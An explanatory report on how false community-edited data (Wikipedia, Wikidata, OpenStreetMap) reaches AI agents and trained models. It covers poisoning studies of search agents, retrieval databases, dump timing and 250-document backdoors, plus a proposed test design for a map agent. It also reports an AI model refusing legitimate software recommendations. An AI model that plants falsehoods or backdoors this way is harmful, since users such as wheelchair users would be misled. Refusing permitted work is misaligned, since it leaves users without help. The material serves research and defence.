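The languages differ so much that an average across them is a poor guide to any one. In the training data, editors had reverted 1% of edits on the Esperanto Wikipedia, 18% on the Arabic and 27% on the Hindi. Anonymous users made 4% of the edits in Urdu and 46% in Malay. Both this model and ORES tended to do worse in languages with more anonymous editing, probably because anonymity is less informative when nearly half of all edits are anonymous.

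Wikimedia's developers have had to allow for these differences in Automoderator, a tool that reverts edits without waiting for a human. In a draft notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker, staff explain that the multilingual model's performance varies more by language than an alternative model's. Administrators who choose the multilingual model therefore have to set their own threshold, between 0.85 and 1. Staff advise them to start high, for example at 0.99, and lower it as they learn how many good edits the tool reverts.

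The 2023 model leaves out edits that create a new page, so it would not have scored the first version of a hoax article. It could have scored later changes to the article.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when vandalism is rare. The following example is only illustrative, because its figures come from different projects. The vandalism rate of 0.2% is Mapbox's estimate for OpenStreetMap, while the recall of 89% and the flagging rate of 2% come from the 2017 Wikidata classifier. In a million edits, they would give:

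| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |
| Other edits | 18,220 | 979,780 | 998,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,780 of the 20,000 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The detector would still help patrollers, since 20,000 edits chosen at random would contain about 40 cases of vandalism. An agent that rejected every flagged edit would be wrong about 91% of the time. The absence of a flag is more informative, because it lowers the chance of vandalism from one in 500 to about one in 4,450.

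Precision figures from research papers can hide this problem. Half of the changesets in Ovid's tests were vandalism, compared with perhaps one in 500 on the live map. If *π* is the share of vandalism, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good edits that the detector flags by mistake, then:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Ovid's recall of 83% and precision of 80% at *π* = 0.5 imply that *f* is about 20%. If *π* were 0.002 and *r* and *f* stayed the same, precision would fall to 0.8%.

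Even with a stricter threshold, most of the changesets Ovid blocked would be good ones. Tempelmeier and Demidova report that Ovid can reach 97% precision if it catches only 20% of the vandalism, and they suggest that this setting could be used to block changesets automatically. At that setting *f* is about 0.6%, so precision on the live map would be about 6%. Based on Mapbox's figure of 30,000 changesets a day, Ovid would block about 12 vandalised changesets and 185 good ones daily, which would give volunteers good reason to switch it off.

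### What past reverts cannot teach

Nearly all these detectors learn from edits that someone has already undone. A false but plausible edit that nobody has noticed goes into the training data as an example of a good edit. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that detectors trained on labelled examples are ineffective against kinds of vandalism missing from those examples.

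Tempelmeier and Demidova assume that vandalism is so rare that they can neglect any they missed in their data. They are probably right that few of their 9,100 "good" changesets were bad. The larger problem is that the "vandalism" examples exclude false edits that a mapper reversed without giving the number of the changeset that had introduced them, such as a false wheelchair tag quietly set back to "no". Ovid therefore had few chances to learn from the kind of falsehood that would matter most to the patient.

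More examples might not be enough, because Ovid's edit features record how many tags an object has, how many are in common use and whether its name changed, but not the value of a particular tag. A false change from wheelchair=no to wheelchair=yes has the same edit features as a true one. Graph2Text does use the value, but "this clinic is wheelchair-accessible" is an ordinary statement even when it's false, unlike a claim that a pop song is a national anthem.

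Sarabadani and colleagues read about 100 unreverted edits by users without special rights and found one case of vandalism. Their data included nearly 22,000 such edits, so about 200 may have been vandalism that went unnoticed, compared with about 400 that someone had reverted. This estimate is based on one edit, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. It also leaves out any falsehood that looked true to the researchers.

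Expert labels have the same weakness. An experienced Wikidata editor judged 1,000 edits to test Graph2Text, and the researchers dropped the 245 marked "not sure". The system's AUC was 0.932 on the rest, which were the edits an expert could judge from a desk. The dropped edits may well have included the plausible claims that only a visit could settle.

A determined vandal can also prepare by building up a convincing account. Tempelmeier and Demidova assume that nobody is trying to evade detection, because OpenStreetMap had no automatic detection at the time. They also note that building up such an account takes a lot of effort, though Zhemao, the hoaxer on Chinese Wikipedia, did it.

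Finally, these detectors do little about outdated tags and honest mistakes. If 8% of a city's wheelchair=yes tags are wrong by accident and 0.4% are deliberately false, a detector that removed 89% of the deliberately false tags would lower the total error rate from 8.4% to about 8.0%.

### Scores an agent can look up

Most detectors serve the volunteers who review new edits, but an agent can also get some scores when it looks up a fact:

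| Data | Detector | What an agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Graph2Text | A score for a given revision, from a public service |
| Wikipedia | Revert-risk models | A score for a given revision, from the same service |
| Wikipedia | Automoderator | No separate score, only the reverts in the page history |
| OpenStreetMap | Ovid and OSMWatchman | Nothing, unless the operator trains and runs the detector |

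Wikimedia hosts its machine-learning models on a service called Lift Wing. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, Graph2Text went live there in November 2025 at an address that outside programs can use. An early version did noticeably worse than the published results, partly because it left out the edited item's name. One of the researchers found the mistakes by comparing the two, and the engineers corrected them before the launch. In load tests, a response took a little over half a second on average. Developers outside Wikimedia have also written software for Lift Wing, such as the library documented in HexDocs' *Wiki.LiftWing*, which requests a score for a Wikipedia article given its language and revision number.

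Each Lift Wing score rates a single revision, not a fact. Suppose the clinic's Wikidata item has had 57 revisions, and the 40th changed its address. If the agent requests the score for the latest revision, it might get a reassuring score for a spelling correction. To check the address, it has to find the revision that set the current one and request that revision's score.

The score estimates whether editors will revert the edit, not whether the address is wrong. The agent also can't treat a score of 0.27 as a 27% chance of a revert, because the training gave extra weight to reverted edits. An operator could work out what the scores mean by collecting a few hundred old edits about clinics and checking how many in each score range were false.

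The agent relies on OpenStreetMap for the clinic's entrance and the route to it, but has no ready-made score to request there. Tempelmeier and Demidova have published their training data, so an operator could build a detector like Ovid and run it on the changeset that set the wheelchair tag. On the live map, though, about 99% of the detector's flags would probably be false alarms.

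## Testing what an agent does with a planted falsehood

Some false records will get past every detector. An agent that reads one might book the taxi, check the clinic's website first, or tell the patient that it couldn't confirm the entrance. An operator can find out which it does by planting a false record where only the agent will read it.

Most published tests of this kind use web pages rather than maps. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether a short false text on a public page would end up in reports that AI agents write. User-generated content is anything the public posts on sites such as Reddit, YouTube or Wikipedia, so it includes community-edited data but is much broader.

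### A false text in three research agents

A deep-research agent takes a question, runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. The researchers tested three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster contained differently worded questions on one subject, such as cancelling a subscription, finding a restaurant or choosing an investment. The researchers picked subjects on which people value strangers' advice and someone could profit from manipulating it, so the results aren't representative of web searches in general.

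They put nothing false on the live web. Instead, they intercepted the agent's searches:

1. The agent sent its queries to Google through a commercial search service.
2. The researchers' software looked for a chosen page in the results. If the page was there, the software added about 13 words to its search snippet, promoting a product or business that doesn't exist.
3. The agent carried on as usual and wrote its report.

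If the search didn't return the page, the software changed nothing. The researchers recorded three events. Exposure means that the agent received the false text, citation means that the report cited the altered page, and mention means that the report named the invented product. No report named it without exposure, so:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. In 1,000 runs, the agent would receive the false text in about 606 and name the invented product in about 307. With one altered page per cluster, the results were:

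| System | Exposure | Citation after exposure | Mention after exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Exposure was high partly because the researchers altered pages that the agents already retrieved often. A mention is also weaker than a recommendation. A report that lists the invented restaurant last of five counts the same as one that ranks it first.

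After an early draft became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions about such substances, with a nonexistent compound as the planted product. The agent received the false text in 99 runs (21.5%), a much lower share than before. It named the compound in 46 of those runs (46.5%), almost the same share as before.

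### Why the systems differed

All three systems used the same language model and search service, so the differences come from how each one handles what it retrieves. Co-STORM puts every search snippet into its notes, so it always cited the altered page after receiving it, but about half of those reports left out the invented product. STORM simulates a conversation among experts with different perspectives, and not all of the experts used the false text. OmniThink passes on only the passages most similar to each section's subject, which removed the false text in some runs.

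STORM had the highest mention rate, even though Co-STORM was slightly more likely to repeat the text after receiving it. STORM retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink. This wider search probably made STORM more likely to find the altered page, although searching widely is often a sensible precaution.

How often a falsehood appeared also depended on its subject. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency. That is plausible, but each percentage comes from only a few runs.

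In a second experiment, the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, with a longer false text at the end. The false text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of exposed reports named the product. A false sentence in a long Wikipedia article might also influence reports despite the text around it, though the researchers didn't test this separately.

Tingwei Zhang, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website "almost the same" (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*). This would explain the results, but the study didn't test the same sentence on both kinds of site.

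### Mostly Reddit, and no commercial agents

Wikipedia features prominently in the study's introduction but barely appears in its results. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied only 6% to 9% of the user-generated pages, or less than 2% of all pages retrieved. This is probably because of the choice of questions, since an encyclopedia is little help in finding a good brunch in Detroit. Questions about a hospital's history or a medical condition might lead an agent to Wikipedia much more often.

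The simulation also kept the false text in place for the whole test. On a real site, the text has to stay up until a search engine indexes it and an agent searches for the subject. If it were available for only a tenth of the relevant searches, Co-STORM's mention rate would fall from 30.7% to about 3%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long such text stays up before moderators remove it. Wikipedia's editors catch most hoaxes quickly, so the overall rates probably overstate the risk from a typical Wikipedia edit, but not from one editors overlook.

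The researchers also put the 176 questions to two commercial agents and counted their citations. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). The researchers did not attack either agent because they considered it unethical to publish falsehoods on the live web. An attack would have required this because both agents search on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't intercept the results.

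The figures measure how often each agent cited pages that the public can write to, which gives a minimum for how many it read. An agent can take a claim from a page and cite something else, so OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove that its agent would resist a false text. Gemini's higher figure also doesn't prove that its agent would repeat one.

### A live edit, and an attack that assumes access

Ron Stoner planted a falsehood on the live web. He registered a website for about $12 and published an invented press release that named him world champion of a card game. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his own site. When he asked a few chatbots who the champion was, they gave his name. He says the paragraph had been on Wikipedia since early 2025 and was gone within minutes after he published the story of the experiment.

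Stoner's test is only anecdotal evidence. He doesn't report how many times he asked or how often a chatbot declined to answer, and he had no comparison without the edit. The chatbots may have relied on his website instead of Wikipedia. The championship also doesn't exist, so there was no true answer to contradict his, as there would be for a question about whether a clinic's entrance has steps. The case still shows that a false claim with a footnote can last for more than a year on a little-read page, and that the footnote may lead back to the person who made the claim.

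Other research doesn't address how a falsehood gets published. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches the passages most relevant to a question from a database and gives them to a language model, and assumed that an attacker could insert texts into that database. For the attack to succeed, the system had to retrieve a false text for the question, and the model had to give the attacker's answer after reading it. With five false texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on one set of questions.

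That rate is much higher than the 22% to 37% in the research-agent study, but the two measure different things. *PoisonedRAG* used several texts written for each question, and each question had a single answer to replace. Its models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are also old. Most importantly, the 97% applies only once the attacker has access to the database. Zou and colleagues justify that assumption by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

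The assumption is strong for a company's private files but very weak for OpenStreetMap, where edits go live before anyone reviews them. The retrieval condition is also easier to meet. A query for a clinic returns that clinic's record, so a false wheelchair tag doesn't have to compete with millions of passages.

### Three defences that did not work well

Zhang and colleagues tested defences at three points: before the agent reads a page, while it reads, and after it has written the report.

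The simplest defence was to block eight user-generated sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This stopped the attack and barely lowered Co-STORM's scores on the researchers' measures. An automatic grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. But the researchers warn that these measures are insensitive to where the information comes from. A fluent report can score well without the first-hand experience a forum would have supplied. Blocking would be useless for the clinic trip, because the route depends on footpath and kerb data from OpenStreetMap.

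The second defence was a perplexity filter, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Some earlier attacks were easy to filter out because they used garbled strings with a high perplexity. In this study the false texts had a lower perplexity than genuine posts, because a language model had written them and people on Reddit write less smoothly. A filter that rejected high-perplexity text would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted advertising. Reversing the filter would not have helped much, since the best of three methods had an AUC of 0.675, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

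The researchers also considered using a language model to judge each retrieved text. They estimated that screening only user-generated pages would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33% to 61%, but they didn't measure how many false texts the screening would catch.

The third defence compared finished reports, since an operator might notice if a falsehood changed a report a great deal. The researchers measured the similarity between each affected report and a clean one on the same question, and between clean reports on different questions within a cluster. Co-STORM's affected reports averaged 0.857 against their clean versions, while clean reports on related questions averaged only 0.723 against one another. One false recommendation changed a report less than rewording the question did. For the clinic trip, the difference could be even smaller,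 with only the door changed in the itinerary.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini, the small model that wrote the research agents' reports, dates from 2024. Three later studies tested newer models, with very different results.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, replaced one to three of the top search results with false pages promoting a product and checked whether the agent recommended it. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, the highest rate. Because the false pages always appeared in the first search, these rates measure how often agents recommended the product after exposure to the pages, not how often they would do so overall.

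Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 39% of cases when given one false source and in 77% when given three that seemed independent. Repeating the same source made little difference. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not control Wikipedia or government sites, so the test did not measure how the models treat false statements on those sites, which they may weight more heavily.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, gave ten agents 120 shopping questions in a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages. They ran each question on the clean collection and on three versions with 770 added pages about invented brands. The false claim was the same in each version but looked better supported, from a bare assertion to one with ratings, certificates and test reports. They also tried a prompt that warned the agent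 about manipulation. Among the runs in which an agent saw an invented brand, it endorsed the brand this often:

| Model | Bare assertion | Apparent evidence | Apparent evidence, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |

The warning helped some models far more than others. With it, the share of runs in which an agent sought and found independent evidence rose from about 2% to 17%, but most agents still never obtained any about the brand they were recommending. The warning also added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question and increased the text processed by about a quarter.

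*DRNoise* (2026) tested a harder situation, using 100 research tasks whose true answers appear in no single document. The agent has to work out each answer from several records, such as a supplier's certificates and delivery logs. The researchers ran each task twice, the second time with one added document that stated a false answer outright. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. On tasks they had solved without the added document, the five models tested gave the false answer 61% to 98% of the time. They often retrieved truthful records but didn't check the false statement against them.

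The clinic trip can have the same structure. The wheelchair tag is a direct statement that the entrance is accessible, while the evidence against it may be scattered across a flight of steps mapped nearby, a photograph of the door, and a remark on the clinic's website about ringing for assistance. An agent that accepts direct statements will rely on the tag without looking for the other evidence.

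The rates differ so much partly because the tasks differ. A report on restaurants can include an invented one alongside four real ones, but a question with a single answer forces the agent to choose. The scoring also varies. Bi and colleagues count "worth considering" as an endorsement, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on their test while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect record on another. All these models already have successors. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's score on one of these tests applies to a map agent.

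### A paired-run test for a map agent

A map agent needs its own test partly because it encounters false data differently from a web agent. A web agent may never come across an altered page, but a map agent that requests a clinic's record will receive it. A false tag can also affect which records the agent sees. If the agent searches only for clinics tagged wheelchair=yes, the results will include a clinic with steps that is falsely tagged "yes". They will omit an accessible clinic falsely tagged "no", so the agent will never read its record. The test therefore has to compare what the agent does with and without the false record, rather than only check the answer for signs of it.

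A safe version would work like this:

1. Copy the city's map data to a private server, with its own search and routing services, and block the agent's access to the live ones. Save copies of the clinics' websites too. Replace the taxi and appointment services with simulations that record a booking but send nothing.
2. Choose clinics whose entrances someone has visited, so that the correct outcome is known.
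3. Prepare two versions of the data that differ in one record. In the first, a clinic with steps has wheelchair=no. In the second, it has wheelchair=yes.
4. Give the agent the same request with each version, using the same model, prompt and tools. Clear its memory and any stored search results between runs.
5. Compare what the agent did.

The agent must not have an account that can edit the real OpenStreetMap. Otherwise it might notice that the live map differs from the altered copy and change the live map to match. Planting the false records on the live map would be worse, because wheelchair users could follow them and volunteers would have to find and remove them.

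Other pairs can test other parts of the trip. One version might lack a flight of steps on the route, another might give last year's opening hours, and a third might contain a clinic that doesn't exist. The altered record should have an ordinary version number, date and changeset. Otherwise, an agent could reject it for lacking an editing history, which a real false edit would have.

Bi and colleagues divide each run into stages, and a map test can do the same:

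| Stage | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A tool returned the altered record, or left out a clinic because of it |
| Acceptance | The agent treated the clinic as step-free |
| Check | The agent consulted the website, the tag's history, a photograph or the clinic itself |
| Action | The agent booked the appointment or the taxi |
| Recovery | The agent found the problem and cancelled in time |

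The right intervention depends on the stage at which an agent fails. A better prompt or a compulsory checking step might help an agent that never checks, but more checking won't help one that checks and then books anyway. Some stages may not be observable, however. Bi and colleagues couldn't measure recovery for GPT-5.6 because its logs contained only tool calls and final answers. Bookings and cancellations appear in the log regardless of how much of the model's reasoning is visible.

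Scoring only the agent's words can give the wrong result in both directions. An agent might write "please confirm access with the clinic" after it has already sent the taxi, which sounds careful but leaves the patient at the steps. Another might phone the clinic, learn about the steps and choose a different clinic, which is the right action even though its answer contains no warning.

Suppose an operator tests 100 trips, once with each version of the data, and counts a booking as unsafe if the agent sends the patient to a door with steps without checking or warning them. With the true records, the agent makes 3 unsafe bookings, perhaps because it misread a tag. With the altered records, it makes 60. It received the altered record in 96 of those runs, including all 60, so:

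P(unsafe booking) = 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.60

The false records raised the rate by 57 percentage points. To see how precise this is, let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the altered version led to an unsafe booking, and *c* the number in which only the true version did. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the increase is:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

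If *b* is 58 and *c* is 1, the interval runs from about 47 to 67 points. That is narrow enough to show that the agent usually trusts the tag, but not to distinguish it from a slightly more careful agent. Repeating each run shows how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance. But runs on the same clinic aren't independent, so the operator should average the repeated runs for each trip rather than count them as extra trips.

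The cost of running the agent is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Hal Triedman told Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, that each run in the research-agent study cost about two cents. At that price, testing 100 trips in two versions, three times each, would take 600 runs and cost about $12. A stronger model would cost more, but visiting the 100 entrances would probably still be the largest expense.

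The result also applies to honest mistakes, which look the same to the agent. If 8% of the city's wheelchair=yes tags are wrong and the agent acts on 60% of wrong tags without checking, about 4.8% of trips to clinics with that tag would end at a door with steps. The estimate assumes the evidence available to the agent in the test resembles what it would find on a real trip.

That assumption should be tested separately. In some pairs, the saved website should mention the steps, and an agent that books anyway has ignored evidence. In others, nothing the agent can read should contradict the tag, so the only safe course is to ask the clinic or tell the patient that the agent couldn't confirm the entrance. A single average over both kinds of pair would not show which problem the agent has.

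An agent could pass all these tests by refusing to book anything, so the operator also has to measure excessive caution. Chen and colleagues found an example when they asked two models to recommend add-on software for an AI agent. With false search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on and wrote out the command to install it in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with genuine search results, and in eight of them it rejected the real software or its add-ons.

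The equivalent check for the clinic trip uses a true correction. One version of the data would have an old, wrong "no", and the other would have a recent edit that changed it to "yes" after the clinic built a ramp. An agent that distrusts every recent change would turn the patient away from a clinic they could enter. A third version with a harmless edit, such as a corrected phone number, would show whether the agent reacts to the edit's content or only to its date.

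### Whether anyone has run this test

There appears to be no published study that alters records in a private copy of OpenStreetMap or similar data and measures what a map agent then does. In *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, Subramanian and Jain (2026) reviewed the literature up to January 2026 on AI systems that work with geographic data. They found no spatial counterpart to the general research on language models' false statements and robustness, and no field tests of proposed safeguards, such as requiring a model to query a map before making a claim about a place. Their review wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and several benchmarks have appeared since.

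Those benchmarks don't test how an agent handles a planted falsehood. *GISAgentBench* (2026) gives agents 349 tasks from professional map analysts and compares their output with reference solutions. The best agent fully solved 32.7% of the tasks. Agents failed mostly because they left out steps or did them in the wrong order. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents can recover when a mapping tool returns an error, but a false wheelchair tag produces no error message. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) measures how faithfully models use the geographic information in their prompts, so a model could score perfectly by repeating a false record exactly.

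The most similar study, *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?* (2025), examines whether travel-planning agents notice misleading hotel and flight listings, and whether later messages can talk them out of a safe choice. It includes an "anti-fraud" agent that looks for suspicious details in each listing. That agent might catch an implausibly cheap hotel, but a false wheelchair=yes tag on a clinic would not look suspicious.

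Much of what a map test needs already exists. Choudhary and colleagues ran their agents on a fixed extract of OpenStreetMap, and the web studies provide methods for pairing runs and logging each stage. A map test still needs a set of clinics whose doors someone has checked in person. Without it, researchers could measure whether an altered tag changes the agent's behaviour, but not whether the original tag was true.

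## Tracing outdated and corrupted copies, including those in trained models

Many agents read a copy of community-edited data, so they can act on a false record long after volunteers have corrected the original. Suppose that at nine o'clock on a Monday morning someone changes the clinic's tag from wheelchair=no to wheelchair=yes, and a mapper changes it back at three in the afternoon. In OpenStreetMap the falsehood lasts six hours. But the mapper's correction changes only OpenStreetMap's own database, and any copy from those six hours keeps the false value until something else removes it:

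| Copy | How the false value gets in | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache, where an agent keeps earlier results to save time | The agent looked up the clinic on Monday morning | The result expires, or the agent looks again |
| Database dump, a file of a site's whole content | The copying program reached the clinic before three o'clock | Nothing; later dumps will be right, but the old file stays as it is |
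| Search index | A crawler read a web page that displays the tag | Another crawl, once the page itself is right |
| Derived map | A company imported the record | The company's next import |
| Model weights, the numbers a language model learns in training | The dump or the web page went into the training data | No simple deletion, though further training may weaken the effect |

Copies are also made from other copies. A company might build its map from Monday's data, a search engine might crawl a page based on that map on Thursday, and an agent might save the page's claim on Friday, four days after the correction. In the Mapbox case, apps showed the false name for New York about three weeks after volunteers had fixed it. Updates about real changes reach copies just as late, so a copy may show a ramp that the clinic has since removed.

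### Why a predictable dump schedule matters

Wikipedia publishes dumps so that people who want the whole encyclopedia don't have to crawl the live site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get a false edit into a dump even if editors soon reverted it.

English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Their speed hardly changed from one dump to the next, so an attacker could predict when a program would reach a given article:

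predicted time = start of new dump + (time of copying in last dump − start of last dump)

If a program copied a hospital's Wikipedia article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the last dump, and the next dump starts at midnight, the program will probably copy the article at about 9:20 a.m. Wikipedia didn't publish these copying times, so the researchers worked them out from the published time of every edit, by checking which edits had made it into the dump. Most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the copying times they later calculated.

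Suppose that a false edit survives for one hour on Wikipedia, that dumps come out every 15 days, and that a company always uses the latest one. An edit made at a random moment has a 1 in 360 chance of being live when the program copies the article, and if it is, it stays in the company's copy for 15 days, or 360 hours. Randomly timed edits therefore spend an average of one hour in the copy, the same as on Wikipedia. If an attacker times an edit to be live when the program copies the article, it stays in the copy for the full 360 hours.

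Carlini and colleagues studied this without making any edits themselves. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, ending in June 2022, to estimate how quickly editors revert bad edits, and found that about 32% of reverts took more than an hour. They then calculated the chance that a well-timed edit would reach the dump, and estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. This is much lower than 32%, partly because they counted an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the article might be copied and survived until the latest.

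The 6.5% is the estimated share of edits that would end up in the dump if someone made one timed edit to every article and nobody stopped them. It does not measure how much of Wikipedia is false. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so an attack on that scale would fail. For a single article, the figure may be too low, because an attacker can repeat the edit after a revert.

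The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict.

### The proposed remedies and what has changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit live for much longer. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, they estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could instead delay each dump by a day and apply any reverts by trusted editors before releasing it. Editors made about half of their reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay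 would cut the remaining vandalism to about a fifth.

Both remedies depend on editors catching the falsehood quickly. Neither would have kept the Zhemao hoaxes out of a dump, because they stayed up for years.

The 6.5% estimate describes dumps from 2022 and is not a current rate. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Large AI companies can now use Wikimedia Enterprise's hourly snapshots and live feeds instead of the public dumps. Hourly snapshots make precise timing less important to an attacker, since any edit that lasts an hour will get into at least one. But the next snapshot after a revert will be clean, so a company that keeps updating its copy can remove the falsehood within about an hour. A model trained on the earlier snapshot will still have learned from the false version.

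The study led to a clearer change in image datasets, many of which list web addresses instead of storing the images. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put something else at the old address. The researchers found that control of 0.01% of a dataset often cost less than $60 a year. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's content. If a file changes, its hash no longer matches the published one. Three other datasets that came out after the study's first version had no hashes.

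Hash checks also fail after harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. An agent that has stored the address of the clinic's website faces a similar risk if the clinic lets its domain expire. The agent could keep a hash of the page and reread the page whenever the hash changes, but a mismatch alone would not be evidence of tampering.

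### What 250 documents can do to a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few false documents among the billions in a large model's training data can give the model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters.

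The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and used more training text for the larger models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models process). These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

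The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The researchers got a similar result with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German.

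Souly and colleagues didn't measure how many false documents it would take to outweigh true ones, so their study doesn't show that 250 false web pages can make any model repeat the false claim that the clinic has a step-free entrance. They used a trigger that was unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data trained the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a large hospital would have to compete with the hospital's own website, news reports and directories.

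Less has been written about the clinic, so fewer sources would contradict a false claim. But models also retain little about such places, as their poor scores in *LimoBench* without tools showed. A model is unlikely to reproduce one false tag from one dump. A hoax that dozens of other websites repeat in their own words is more dangerous, because it appears many times in the training data.

It is also unclear how long a backdoor lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model was small compared with commercial systems. Still, the result shows that a bigger training set doesn't by itself protect a model against a fixed number of malicious documents.

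### AI-written text in Wikipedia

Text also flows from models back into the sources. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran AI-text detectors on new articles. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, which were almost certainly written by humans. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of the new English articles. Roughly one in five of those flags would be a false alarm, so the true share would be about 4% if the detectors had caught all the AI text. Detectors miss some, so the share was probably higher. The estimate covers only new articles from 2024, not Wikipedia as a whole.

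On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The old guideline covered only new articles written from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and a large majority supported the change.

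Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the policy's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language. According to the policy, a copyedit can change the meaning of a text so that its sources no longer support it. For example, a model might shorten "step-free access from the east entrance" to "step-free access", and the footnote would still look right. Translation carries a similar risk, as editors of the small-language editions have found.

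A ban on AI text doesn't remove what is already there, and it is hard to enforce against text that reads well. Editors have also had to deal with software that edits on its own. Gizmodo reports that they banned one AI agent, whose operator called the ban an "overreaction". He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so a person was at least partly directing it.

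AI-generated text can make a false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a model learned from an old dump that a hospital has a ramp on its north side, and an editor uses that model to draft a paragraph for the hospital's article. An agent later finds that the article matches what its own model learned in training. Both may come from a single false edit that someone reverted years ago.

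### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

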